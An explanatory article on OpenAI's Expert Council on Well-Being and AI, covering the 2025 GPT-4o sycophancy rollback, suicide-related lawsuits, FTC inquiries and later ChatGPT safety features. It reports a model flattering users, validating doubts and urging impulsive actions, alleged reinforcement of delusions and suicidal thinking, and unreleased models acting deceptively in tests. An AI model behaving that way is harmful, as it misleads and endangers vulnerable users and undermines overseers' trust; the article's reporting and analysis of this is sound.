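# OpenAI's Expert Council on Well-Being and AI

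## The failures of 2025 and the council that followed

OpenAI's Expert Council on Well-Being and AI is a group of outside researchers and clinicians who advise the company on how its products affect people's emotions, motivation and mental health. The company's chatbot, ChatGPT, had more than 900 million weekly users by February 2026, according to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026). OpenAI announced the council, which had eight members, on 14 October 2025 and kept the decisions for itself.

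OpenAI announced the council late in 2025, a difficult year for the company. In April it had withdrawn a version of its GPT-4o model that flattered users too much. In August the parents of a 16-year-old sued the company over his death. In September the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, opened an inquiry into chatbots that act as companions. People still disagree about how much the council matters, largely over whether OpenAI acted on its advice and whether ChatGPT became safer for vulnerable users.

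### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to flatter or agree with users at the cost of truth or of their interests. OpenAI's post-mortem of 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), reported that, beyond flattery, the updated model was "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions, or reinforcing negative emotions". Someone who suspects the neighbours of spying, or who is about to quit a job in a rage, may badly need to hear some disagreement, so a fault in tone can also be a safety problem. OpenAI named mental health, emotional over-reliance and risky behaviour among its concerns.

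The fault came from the way OpenAI trains its chat models. The company starts with a base model trained to predict text, then fine-tunes it on examples of ideal answers, some written by people and some by other models. Next, in reinforcement learning, the model writes responses to a prompt, a set of reward signals scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The signals include correctness, helpfulness, safety, whether users like the answer, and whether it fits the Model Spec, OpenAI's public document on how its models should behave. The weight given to each signal shapes the resulting model.

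For the April update, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. A thumbs-down is useful because it usually means something went wrong, but people also tend to reward answers that agree with them. OpenAI concluded that the update's changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

Suppose a reply's total score is p + 0.5u, where p is the primary signal and u is user approval. A frank reply with p = 0.8 and u = 0.4 scores 1.0, while a flattering reply with p = 0.6 and u = 0.9 scores 1.05. The flattering reply scores higher overall, although the frank reply would score higher on the primary signal alone. These numbers are invented, and OpenAI gave no real weights, but training can start to favour flattery in this way without anyone choosing to reward it.

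Besides the thumbs signal, the update included changes to memory (what ChatGPT retains about a user) and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately, but the company's "early assessment" was that together they had made the model more sycophantic. It had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter post from a few days earlier, OpenAI had attributed the problem more simply to putting too much weight on short-term feedback and not fully accounting for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

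OpenAI ran several checks before launching the new model, and most came back positive. Its offline evaluations, which are standard test sets, generally looked good, as did the A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the model. But OpenAI counts thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback in such tests, so the A/B test partly measured the approval that the model had learned to win. The safety evaluations that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users, although OpenAI also tested answers to questions about suicide and health. No evaluation in the launch process tracked sycophancy. OpenAI was also researching emotional reliance, meaning attachment to a chatbot strong enough to displace relationships, duties or well-being, but it had not made that research part of the process either.

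The only warning came from experienced OpenAI staff, who talk to each new model before release in sessions the company calls "vibe checks". Some of these testers reported that the model "felt" slightly off. They did not name sycophancy as the problem, and some were more worried about a change in tone and style. OpenAI had good numbers to weigh against this vague warning, and it launched the model because the users who had tried it liked it. It later wrote that "this was the wrong call". The testers were model designers who knew the Model Spec well, and OpenAI mentioned no psychologist or psychiatrist among them.

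OpenAI began rolling out the GPT-4o update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday it could see problems with the model's behaviour, and late that night it tried to limit the damage by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before every conversation. On Monday 28 April it began fully restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI then promised to treat behavioural faults, such as deception or a bad personality, as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence was a tester's impression and the A/B tests looked good. It also promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process, give hands-on testing more weight, and consider an opt-in "alpha" phase for volunteers. The programmer Simon Willison had found the first post "relatively thin", but he was much happier with the second, which he compared to a good engineering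 post-mortem after an outage (Willison, 2025). The second post is unusually candid, but it is the company's account of its own training, written within a week of the rollback.

Near the end of that post, OpenAI acknowledged that people had begun using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier, and that this had not been a primary focus.

### The lawsuits

On 26 August 2025, Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in San Francisco over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam. He died on 11 April, two weeks before OpenAI released the April update, so the update could not have contributed to his death. His parents' complaint is about GPT-4o as it was before the update, so undoing the update could not address it.

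Other deaths were in the news by then. Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* described two cases: a 56-year-old man who killed his mother and himself after ChatGPT had reportedly reinforced his paranoid delusions, and a 29-year-old woman who had asked ChatGPT for help with her suicide note. ChatGPT had not encouraged her, but it had not alerted anyone either. OpenAI responded on 2 September with a 120-day plan. It would send some sensitive conversations to slower reasoning models, which it said applied safety rules more consistently. Within the month, it would also let parents link their accounts to their teenagers' accounts.

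By mid-November the number of suits in California courts had grown to eight, and the plaintiffs' lawyers petitioned to consolidate them. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), a post on a law professors' blog, reproduces the lawyers' breakdown of the cases, with a warning that it is partisan. Five of the eight concerned the deaths of people aged 16, 17, 23, 26 and 48. In the other three, users sued over harm to themselves.

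The plaintiffs make broadly similar claims, which National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) summarizes. They say that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thinking and contributed to users' psychological decline. They blame its design, and in the petition their lawyers pointed to a memory that stored intimate details, humanlike mannerisms, "heightened sycophancy", a push to keep conversations going, and round-the-clock availability that could crowd out other people. These are one side's claims. OpenAI has conceded that the April update was sycophantic, which makes that part of the argument somewhat more plausible, but the concession concerns one short-lived version and does not establish that any version caused a death.

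Judge Stephen Murphy granted the petition on 3 February 2026. By then four more suits had joined, bringing the total to twelve. San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) coordinated them as Judicial Council Coordination Proceeding No. 5431, the ChatGPT Product Liability Cases. OpenAI supported the move. Matthew Raine opposed it, as did First County Bank, which represents the estate of the mother killed in the murder-suicide. Coordination spares a company from litigating the same issues in several courts. It also paused all twelve cases, including the Raines', the oldest, until a new judge took over. Later that month OpenAI asked the public to reserve judgment, saying that initial filings often leave out many of the circumstances.

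The new judge, Ethan Schulman, approved a leadership team for the plaintiffs in August 2026, with four co-lead counsel and a six-member steering committee, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). Microsoft is now also a defendant. By 1 December the proceeding had grown to 33 suits, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026).

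Much now depends on whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. Under strict product liability, a manufacturer pays for harm from a defective product even if it took reasonable care. The Raines rely on this doctrine and argue that ChatGPT failed to perform as safely as an ordinary customer would expect, as *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) explains. OpenAI replies that ChatGPT is a service, to which the doctrine does not apply. If OpenAI wins that point, the families could presumably still pursue their negligence claims, but they would have to prove that the company was careless.

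One of the newest cases concerns events after OpenAI announced the council. Charbel Habib, a father from Lebanon interviewed for KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*, lost his 15-year-old son Mathias in April 2026. He alleges that ChatGPT drew the boy into dark philosophical conversations and did not end them when he spoke of suicide. The family's lawyers said in a press release that Mathias had no history of mental health problems (Tech Justice Law, 2026). No court has tested either claim.

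In a separate but related federal case, the estate of Stein-Erik Soelberg, the man who killed his mother, is suing OpenAI. A judge let the suit go ahead in April 2026, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. Like the coordination order, that ruling does not decide whether the claims are true.

States have also sued OpenAI, beginning with Florida in June 2026. On 14 October, exactly a year after OpenAI announced the council, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate but coordinated suits. They mainly allege that OpenAI told the public, and parents in particular, that its products were safe when they were not. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) point out in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the states also treat sycophancy and the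 imitation of emotion as evidence that the company set out to build dependency. This goes further than OpenAI's post-mortems, which describe an accident.

### The federal inquiry

On 11 September 2025 the FTC ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to explain how they test and monitor the effects of companion chatbots on children and teenagers. The commissioners, who voted 3-0, asked among other things how the companies make money from user engagement, how they measure harm before and after release, and what they tell parents. They issued the orders under section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which covers wide-ranging studies without "a specific law enforcement purpose" (FTC, 2025), so OpenAI was not facing charges. No report from the study appears to have come out by early December 2026.

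The FTC has since opened a more forceful investigation. It began in the summer of 2026, and the agency confirmed it on 30 September, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*. Two weeks later the FTC sent OpenAI and its rival Anthropic civil investigative demands, which are subpoenas used to gather evidence before a possible lawsuit. Each was more than 50 pages long, as Curi (2026) reported in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*. The immediate cause was a series of incidents in which unreleased models hacked websites or behaved deceptively in tests, not harm to distressed users. But the FTC also asked for marketing materials and documents on safeguards, so the investigation could still cover what OpenAI told the public about ChatGPT's safety.

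### The council

OpenAI consulted some of the future members before the council formally existed. It announced the council on 14 October in *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025), which dates the first informal conversations to "earlier this year". While developing parental controls, which let a parent link to a teenager's account and limit its use, the company asked individual experts which controls to build first and how to notify a parent whose child seemed to be in distress. OpenAI said their feedback shaped the tone of those messages. The company then widened its search to include more people from psychology, psychiatry and human-computer interaction. The council first met, in person, in the week before the announcement, and members were introduced to the teams they would advise.

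Becker's Behavioral Health's *OpenAI forms AI, well-being council*, a trade press report, confirms that there were eight members at the start.

| Member | Position in October 2025 | Field |
|---|---|---|
| David Bickham | Research director, Digital Wellness Lab, Boston Children's Hospital; Harvard Medical School | Social media and young people's mental health |
| Mathilde Cerioli | Chief scientific officer, everyone.AI (a nonprofit on AI and children) | AI and children's cognitive and emotional development |
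| Munmun De Choudhury | Professor of interactive computing, Georgia Tech | Computational study of online technology and mental health |
| Tracy Dennis-Tiwary | Professor of psychology, Hunter College; co-founder, Arcade Therapeutics | Technology and emotional well-being; digital games for mental health |
| Sara Johansen | Clinical assistant professor, Stanford; founder of its Digital Mental Health Clinic | Digital technology in mental health care |
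| David Mohr | Professor, Northwestern; director, Center for Behavioral Intervention Technologies | Technology to prevent and treat depression and anxiety |
| Andrew Przybylski | Professor of human behaviour and technology, Oxford | Effects of social media and video games on motivation and well-being |
| Robert Ross | Former chief executive, The California Endowment; trained as a paediatrician | Public health and health philanthropy |

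The council has strong expertise in young people and in how technology affects mood and development. None of its eight members was primarily a suicide-prevention specialist, which critics soon noticed.

OpenAI says members will "advise" the company, "pose questions" and "help define" healthy ways for people of any age to interact with AI. They do this through regular check-ins and recurring meetings on subjects such as how a model should behave in sensitive situations and what guardrails would help. Their work covers ChatGPT and Sora, OpenAI's video generator. The announcement gives the council no power to approve or delay a release, and no right to see internal data. "We remain responsible for the decisions we make," OpenAI wrote, which also leaves the company free to reject the council's advice. On the day of the announcement, for instance, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made public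 a plan to allow erotic conversations for adults, later known as adult mode.

In April, OpenAI overruled people who told it that something was off with the new model, because the numbers looked good. It promised in May to let that kind of judgment block a launch, but the promise was about its own review process, in which it gave the council no stated part. Outside experts can supply knowledge that model designers lack, but an advisory role leaves open whether anyone has to listen to them.

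OpenAI also gets clinical advice from the Global Physician Network, which is easy to confuse with the council. The network is much larger, with more than 90 physicians in 30 countries as of September 2025, according to Axios. A group of mental health clinicians and researchers within it helps shape the model's behaviour and policies and tests how ChatGPT responds in realistic situations, while the council discusses the broader approach, such as what well-being is and which protections to build. If ChatGPT now answers suicidal users better than it did, the clinical influence more likely came from the network. But OpenAI sometimes credits both groups, as it did in February 2026 for work on a feature that lets adults name a trusted contact, which makes it hard to tell who contributed what.

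In its announcement, OpenAI did not say whether council members are paid, how long they serve, or whether they have signed confidentiality agreements. It also did not commit to publishing their recommendations or its replies. The closest it came was a line about "sharing what comes out of this work", with no form or date. Outsiders therefore cannot check from the announcement what members are free to say or what they told the company, though this does not prove that the members lack independence.

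The membership list has also changed. A copy of the announcement stored in June 2026 lists only six members, without Johansen and Przybylski, and no longer describes the council as "eight-person". The page still has its original date of 14 October 2025, and OpenAI still thanks "this initial group" on it, so a new reader would naturally take the six for the founding members. OpenAI gives no reason or date for the change on the page. Of the six, only Ross has a medical degree.

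## What supporters and critics say about the council

OpenAI has said since before it named the council's members that the experts advise and the company decides. Critics object to the choice of experts, their lack of power, or the idea that OpenAI lacked advice. Few have criticised the council by name. Families' lawyers and child-safety groups have mostly attacked OpenAI's conduct in general, sometimes before the council formally existed, so their arguments apply to the council only indirectly.

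### The case for an advisory role

When OpenAI announced plans for parental controls in September 2025, it said the council would advise on "product, research and policy decisions" while the company "remains accountable for the choices we make", according to Fox Business' *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT parental controls with help of mental health experts*. OpenAI wanted the experts to help define and measure well-being, set priorities and design later safeguards.

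A reasonable argument against giving the council a veto is that its members would control decisions whose consequences they do not bear. If ChatGPT harms someone, the family will sue OpenAI, not the council's members. A veto would also let OpenAI blame the council when a decision turned out badly.

Researchers are also most helpful while a product is still easy to change. For example, a chatbot can display a crisis line number when a user seems to be in danger, but the user can easily ignore it. Johannes Heidecke, who leads safety systems at OpenAI, told Platformer that the company was exploring ways to connect people with mental health professionals or let them message an emergency contact at the press of a button. He added that OpenAI needed "to do a lot more work with the experts" to find the best approach. Engineers are poorly placed to judge whether a suicidal person would press such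 a button, or how a frightened friend would react to the message.

OpenAI later released Trusted Contact, which lets an adult name someone for the company to notify if the adult's ChatGPT use suggests a serious safety risk. OpenAI said in *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* that the council and the Global Physician Network had informed the work. In a 2026 OpenAI product announcement, Munmun De Choudhury, the council member from Georgia Tech, called the feature "a step forward to human empowerment, especially during moments of vulnerability". She may well be sincere, but praise from an adviser in the company's own publicity is weak evidence that the feature works.

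De Choudhury has also taken the view that a bond with a machine can be better than none. Someone who is isolated or cannot get a therapy appointment may have nobody else to talk to, so for them comparing a chatbot with a good friend is irrelevant. The council seems to have started with a similar view. Its first meeting dealt mainly with the positive possibilities of AI, including support for people with less access to help offline, according to *OpenAI establishes welfare council for ChatGPT*, an ICT&health article from 23 October 2025.

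The argument is weaker for people who do have someone to turn to. If a chatbot gradually replaces friends and family, the user ends up with less support than before, and the plaintiffs in California say this happened to them or their relatives. De Choudhury's praise for Trusted Contact fits her general view, because the feature tries to lead users from the chatbot back to a person. In January 2026 the council's members unanimously opposed adult mode, partly because they feared emotional dependence, The Decoder reported, citing a Wall Street Journal article.

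However, early access improves a design only if OpenAI acts on the advice it receives. The company promises to remain "accountable" without saying to whom. It currently answers mainly to courts and regulators, usually after someone has been harmed.

### The missing suicide-prevention specialist

Ars Technica, a technology news site, quickly made the most specific criticism of the council, that OpenAI had not included a suicide-prevention specialist. ICT&health repeated the point. Dozens of these specialists had urged the company only weeks earlier to consult people with that expertise. The omission was especially noticeable because the Raine lawsuit was pending.

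The Jed Foundation, a charity that works to prevent suicide among teenagers and young adults, warns in a separate appeal, *Open Letter to the AI and Technology Industry*, that young people ask AI about things they may hesitate to discuss with anyone else, including suicidal thoughts. The foundation points out that young people use these systems as crisis counsellors, though nobody designed them for that.

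A specialist could help with choices that look simple to outsiders. Charbel Habib, for instance, faults ChatGPT for not ending such conversations with his son. Ending a conversation might stop a chatbot from making things worse, or it might leave a desperate person feeling rejected. General knowledge of technology and well-being isn't enough to tell which is more likely, and the answer may depend on how the chatbot ends the conversation and whom it brings in.

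In August 2026 OpenAI said it would start alerting parents with linked accounts when a teenager had unsafe conversations about disordered eating. Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, who studies eating disorders at Washington University in St. Louis, told Engadget for *Child safety experts are skeptical of OpenAI's ChatGPT for Teens* that she favoured the alerts because one of the most effective treatments for adolescents relies on parents to help restore the patient's weight. She also said that some parents contribute to the problem. Someone without her background might see the alerts only as a trade-off between safety and privacy, and overlook the family's role in treatment.

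OpenAI's defenders can point to De Choudhury, who has worked on detecting suicide risk. Her work is relevant because ChatGPT cannot respond well to a danger it has failed to notice. But in several of the lawsuits, the families say that the user told ChatGPT about suicidal thoughts outright, and their complaint is about what it said next. Clinicians who treat suicidal patients know more about how to respond. Ursula Whiteside, for example, is a clinical psychologist who teaches for Zero Suicide, an initiative to improve suicide care in health systems. The psychiatrist Allen Frances turned to her for a 2025 Psychiatric Times article on how ChatGPT should treat suicidal users.

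The physician network is better evidence that OpenAI had some access to the relevant expertise. In its October announcement, OpenAI listed crisis intervention among the fields that the network's work on ChatGPT covers. By the launch of Trusted Contact, the network had grown to more than 260 licensed physicians in 60 countries, and OpenAI had also worked with the American Psychological Association.

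The criticism still has some force when applied to the council itself, because the physician network mostly works on ChatGPT's responses. A suicide-prevention specialist on the council might have advised on earlier choices, such as whether to let a distressed teenager talk to a chatbot for hours at all. Fox Business reported in September that OpenAI would bring in experts on eating disorders, substance use and adolescent health. The company may have meant the physician network, since none of the council's eight members worked mainly on eating disorders or substance use.

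OpenAI could easily have appointed a specialist to the council, so the omission is puzzling. But the criticism has limited force, because any specialist who joined could only have advised the company.

### Advice without power

OpenAI chose the council's members, the council cannot block a product, and OpenAI has no duty to publish or answer its advice. Critics worry that, even if the members are capable and sincere, nothing obliges the company to listen when following their advice would lose it users or money.

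OpenAI replies that it must make the decisions itself because it is responsible for them. This is a good argument against giving the council a veto, but a much weaker one against publishing its advice. The company could keep every decision and still release a short summary of the council's recommendations, along with OpenAI's reasons for accepting or rejecting each one. There is a case for some confidentiality, because members who see unreleased products cannot discuss them freely and may speak more frankly in private. But OpenAI could address much of this by publishing the summary after a product launches.

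OpenAI has accepted firmer rules for other outside groups. In November 2026 it announced a pilot in which four organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, assess its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring systems from inside the company. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out protocols for publication, disputes, conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods. The council gives general advice rather than examining models, so it would not need identical terms, but OpenAI evidently considers written rules on publication and conflicts of interest compatible with running its own business.

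A powerless council might also do some harm by shielding OpenAI from blame. Jay Edelson, the Raine family's lawyer, came close to saying this in September 2025, when he described OpenAI's response as "vague promises and public relations", according to Quartz. He was responding to an announcement that mentioned the planned council, but he mainly criticized the company for not taking ChatGPT off the market. Two months later, Frances wrote of "meaningless public relations gestures toward safety", also referring to OpenAI as a whole.

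Applied to the council, the argument would be that OpenAI picks the advisers, can ignore them without anyone finding out, and mentions them in public when that makes a product look safer. Customers, regulators and courts would then blame the company less.

OpenAI picked the council's members and has a tie to at least one member's employer. Its *Why teens deserve access to safe AI* (2026) lists everyone.AI, where Mathilde Cerioli is chief scientific officer, among the organisations the company works with to share best practices. It does not say whether any money was involved. But people chosen by a company can still oppose it, as the council did over adult mode. The same list of partners included Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that advises families on technology. Three months later, the *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* from the nonprofit's Youth AI Safety Institute rated the product an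 "Unacceptable Risk".

The claim that OpenAI can ignore advice unnoticed is only partly true, because the Wall Street Journal reported the argument over adult mode. The argument did not become public through any OpenAI procedure, though, and outsiders cannot tell how many other disagreements there have been, if any.

There is better evidence that OpenAI uses the council in its publicity. It credited the council twice for work on Trusted Contact. In July it named the council among the experts it works closely with, in a passage about keeping its policies "informed by independent expertise". De Choudhury's praise appeared on OpenAI's website, while a newspaper reported the members' objections to adult mode. Someone reading only the company's posts could easily conclude that the council and OpenAI always agree.

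The last step in the argument, that the council protects OpenAI from lawsuits and government scrutiny, is the weakest. Private suits, state suits and federal scrutiny have all increased since OpenAI announced the council. The company might have faced even more without it, but the council has provided little protection, if that was its purpose.

The council's legal value to OpenAI may depend on how the courts settle the product-or-service dispute. Under strict product liability, evidence that the company took advice would help it little. In a negligence case, OpenAI could cite the council as a sign of care, but plaintiffs could try to show that the council had warned of a danger and that OpenAI went ahead anyway. Asking eight outside experts for their honest opinion would therefore be risky for a company that wanted only protection from blame.

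The argument that the council shields OpenAI is therefore more convincing about the company's publicity than about its liability. OpenAI could answer most of this criticism by publishing the council's advice, because readers could then see the objections alongside the praise.

### Whether OpenAI lacked advice at all

Other critics think no council could have fixed OpenAI's problems. In their view, eight excellent researchers would not have prevented the April update unless they could change how OpenAI trains models or decides to launch them.

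Frances argues that a safe chatbot would flatter users less and hold their attention less, making it less popular and much less profitable. If he is right, OpenAI has a lasting reason to reject the council's most important advice. Bereaved parents made a similar accusation in a letter of 27 October 2025, which the campaign group Fairplay publicised in *Survivor Parents Skewer OpenAI CEO for Harassing Family of Dead Teen*. They blamed "intentional decisions" to addict users and maximise profits, and wrote amid reports that OpenAI had loosened its restrictions on conversations about self-harm some months before Adam Raine died. The letter was not about the council, which OpenAI had announced less than two weeks earlier.

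These critics want different remedies. Edelson wanted OpenAI to withdraw the product, and dismissed the September announcement as the work of its "crisis management team", according to DRG News (2025). Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project (2025), which campaigns for tighter regulation of technology companies, called for state AI laws and the Kids Online Safety Act, a federal bill. She argued in August 2025, before the council existed, that companies such as OpenAI may have the means to prevent harm but lack the will. If the problem is a lack of will, a law or a large damages award might help, but more expert advice would not.

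Others want outside checks. Josh Golin, Fairplay's executive director, told Engadget in August 2026 that OpenAI's protections for teenagers had "no accountability mechanism". He said the company should have tried its new alerts on a smaller group first, to learn both whether they flagged the right conversations and whether they left teenagers better off. Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media noted that OpenAI had published no error rates for its age prediction system. Both men were judging ChatGPT for Teens, not the council, but they wanted evidence that private advice does not produce.

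A council that serves one company can hardly set standards for the rest of the industry. Saltz and Leibowicz (2026) argue in *AI and Suicide Prevention* that millions of people already use chatbots for mental health support, though the chatbots lack the clinical validation, shared standards and coordinated oversight this role requires. They wrote the primer alongside a workshop that brought together AI companies, clinicians, policymakers and people with lived experience.

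Safety work also depends on money and staff. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that could not keep up with the millions of ChatGPT messages it had to search. The council could recommend that OpenAI expand the team but could not hire anyone itself.

Techdirt's *Before We Blame AI For Suicide* responds to the lawsuits by arguing that people should be wary of blaming a chatbot for a suicide, since experienced clinicians often cannot predict one. It cites Igor Galynker, a psychiatrist who lost three patients to suicide in nearly 40 years, none of whom had told him that they meant to harm themselves. This is a good reason for caution about any single death, but it does not excuse a bad answer to someone who has stated a suicidal intention, because the risk is then much easier to recognize.

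OpenAI can also say that it has begun to open its methods to outsiders. In September 2026 it released MentalHealthBench, a public set of tests for how AI models handle realistic conversations about mental health. *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) reports that OpenAI developed the tests with more than 80 licensed experts. Other researchers can now run the tests to check the company's claims. This falls short of an audit, because OpenAI led the design and the tests cannot measure how real users fare over months of conversation.

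Still, advisers probably had something to offer. OpenAI's launch checks for the April update measured neither sycophancy nor emotional reliance, and a company will struggle to block a launch over a problem it has not measured. Psychologists know how to measure dependence and well-being, and OpenAI had said in September that it wanted the council's help with this. Their measures could have changed a launch decision if OpenAI had built them into its process and been willing to act on a bad result. This work would still be useful alongside regulation and lawsuits, because regulators and courts also need a way to tell a safe chatbot from a harmful one.

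Much of the disagreement is about two factual questions: whether the council's advice changed any of OpenAI's decisions, especially where following it was expensive, and whether ChatGPT became safer for vulnerable users. Either could be true without the other, since OpenAI might have followed advice that did not help, or made ChatGPT safer for reasons unrelated to the council.

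## Whether OpenAI acted on the council's advice

Between September 2025 and August 2026, OpenAI made six main changes to ChatGPT that matter for vulnerable users. It names the council as a contributor to only one of them, Trusted Contact. It also says individual members helped with the parental controls, which it released two weeks before announcing the council.

| Change | Date | Whom OpenAI credits |
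|---|---|---|
| Parental controls | September 2025 | Individual council members, for priorities and the wording of alerts; also unnamed experts, advocacy groups and policymakers |
| Model update | October 2025 | More than 170 mental health experts |
| Age prediction | Early 2026 | Unnamed experts, for the under-18 rules it triggers |
| Retirement of GPT-4o | February 2026 | Nobody; OpenAI pointed to low use |
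| Trusted Contact | May 2026 | The council, the Global Physician Network and the American Psychological Association |
| ChatGPT for Teens | August 2026 | Unnamed experts; also teachers and scientists, for its study mode |

### How the changes work

On 29 September 2025, OpenAI announced that parental controls were open to all ChatGPT users (*Introducing parental controls*, 2025). A parent and a teenager aged at least 13 link their accounts through an email invitation. The teenager's account then gets extra protection against graphic content and viral challenges. According to the technology news site Thurrott (2025), the parent can manage features such as memory, voice mode and image generation, and can set hours when ChatGPT will not work.

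OpenAI's parental alerts begin with software that looks for signs that a teenager may be thinking of self-harm. When it finds some, a small, specially trained team reviews the situation. If the team sees acute distress, OpenAI contacts the parents by email, text message and push alert, unless they have opted out. The company expected some false alarms. A missed danger would be worse, and *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026) covered a report of one in October.

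OpenAI wanted the alerts to feel "caring and respectful". It thanked individual council members for their help with the controls, which is the most specific credit it has given them. The credit is modest enough to be believable. An alert that reads like an accusation could start an argument at home when the teenager needs help. But rewording a message costs the company almost nothing, so the example is weak evidence of how OpenAI treats advice that is expensive to follow.

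*What we know about ChatGPT’s new parental controls* (2025), a New York Times article reprinted in The Star, reported that OpenAI also worked with Common Sense Media to develop the controls. Council members and ConnectSafely, an online safety nonprofit, later reviewed a family guide to responsible AI use, according to OpenAI's entry in Better Internet for Kids' *About our SID activities*.

In August 2025 OpenAI introduced a new default model, GPT-5, which was less validating and pushed back against delusional thinking, according to a New York Times report excerpted in Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*. The company said the October update made the model better at recognizing users in distress and calming the conversation. OpenAI wrote on 14 October that improvements to the main model were already under way. The council had first met only a week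 earlier, so as a body it had little time to influence those improvements.

OpenAI planned to send sensitive conversations to reasoning models using a router, software that picks a model according to the conversation. In *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025), OpenAI said the switch would happen even if the user had chosen another model.

Age prediction estimates whether a user is under 18, so OpenAI does not have to ask everyone for identification. If the system classifies someone as a minor, ChatGPT applies its teenage protections automatically, even when no parent has linked an account.

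OpenAI removed GPT-4o, the model behind the sycophancy episode, from ChatGPT in February 2026. It had also removed the model when it launched GPT-5, but brought it back for paying users within days because many of them missed it. The reason OpenAI gave for the 2026 removal was that only about 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. It did not give emotional reliance as the reason, though an adviser worried about that might well have recommended retiring the model.

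Trusted Contact, which OpenAI began rolling out on 7 May 2026, works much like the parental alerts, but for adults who opt in. A user picks one other adult in ChatGPT's settings, and that person has a week to accept. If the monitoring software detects talk of self-harm that suggests a serious danger, ChatGPT first tells the user that it may notify the contact and suggests ways to start a conversation with them. Trained reviewers then look at the case, which OpenAI aims to do within an hour. If they agree that the danger may be serious, the contact gets a short email, text or in-app message. It gives the general reason for concern and links to advice on sensitive conversations, but includes nothing the user wrote, to protect their privacy. Either person can end the arrangement at any time.

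On 18 August 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens, which brings many of these protections together. Users get it automatically if they give an age of 13 to 17 or if age prediction places them under 18. *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) describes break reminders, a study mode that guides pupils through a problem, and stricter rules for the model, which should not use romantic language, encourage emotional dependence or imply that it has feelings. OpenAI says in the post that "developmental science and guidance from experts" informed its principles for under-18s. The post does not mention the council, although several members study young people and technology and OpenAI had named the council in another post about teenagers in July.

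### What a credit can show

Outsiders can't tell whether advice changed a decision unless they know what OpenAI intended beforehand, what the adviser recommended and what the company then did. OpenAI usually reports only the finished product and the names of people it consulted. It could truthfully write that an adviser had informed the work whether the adviser proposed a feature, improved it, approved a finished design, or argued against it and lost.

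The idea for Trusted Contact, for example, predates the council. OpenAI listed connections to trusted contacts among its four priorities in late August 2025, more than a month before the council first met, though it was already consulting some of the future members. The council experts whom OpenAI credited in February 2026 may have shaped details such as warning the user before alerting the contact, or leaving the conversation out of the alert, which could affect whether people are willing to sign up. OpenAI has not said who suggested which step.

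Even when outsiders can see that OpenAI followed a piece of advice, they may not be able to tell why. Researchers at OpenAI and MIT studied heavy users of ChatGPT and published their findings in March 2025. The work led to the idea of nudging people in very long sessions to take a break. According to a New York Times report reproduced by MIT Media Lab, some people at OpenAI thought the study was too small and not rigorous enough. The company set the idea aside for months, until it heard how badly some users had been affected. OpenAI could fairly credit the researchers with the idea, but the reports of harm seem to have persuaded it to act.

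The lack of a credit also proves little, because OpenAI may have asked David Bickham or Mathilde Cerioli, who both study how technology affects children, about ChatGPT for Teens without naming them in the launch post. A better test would be a case in which the council and OpenAI wanted different things, but only one such case is public.

### The adult mode dispute

On 14 October 2025, hours after OpenAI introduced the council, Altman wrote on X that ChatGPT would allow "erotica for verified adults" from December, as 404 Media's *ChatGPT's Hail Mary* reported. He said OpenAI had made ChatGPT restrictive out of concern for mental health, which made it less enjoyable for many people without such problems. Tangermann's *Details Emerge About OpenAI's "Adult Mode"* quotes his claim that the company had since been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues". The timing was odd, because the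 council's eight members were supposed to help OpenAI with those issues. Altman had not warned his employees about the announcement.

Critics of the plan to allow erotica included the billionaire Mark Cuban and the National Center on Sexual Exploitation, a campaign group. Altman replied that OpenAI was "not the elected moral police of the world" and compared the plan to age ratings for films, Fortune (2025) reported. He said the company would still respond appropriately to users in a mental health crisis. This answer is reasonable for adults who are well and want erotica, but it is less adequate for a lonely person who is slowly getting attached to a chatbot, because that person may never be in a crisis that software could detect.

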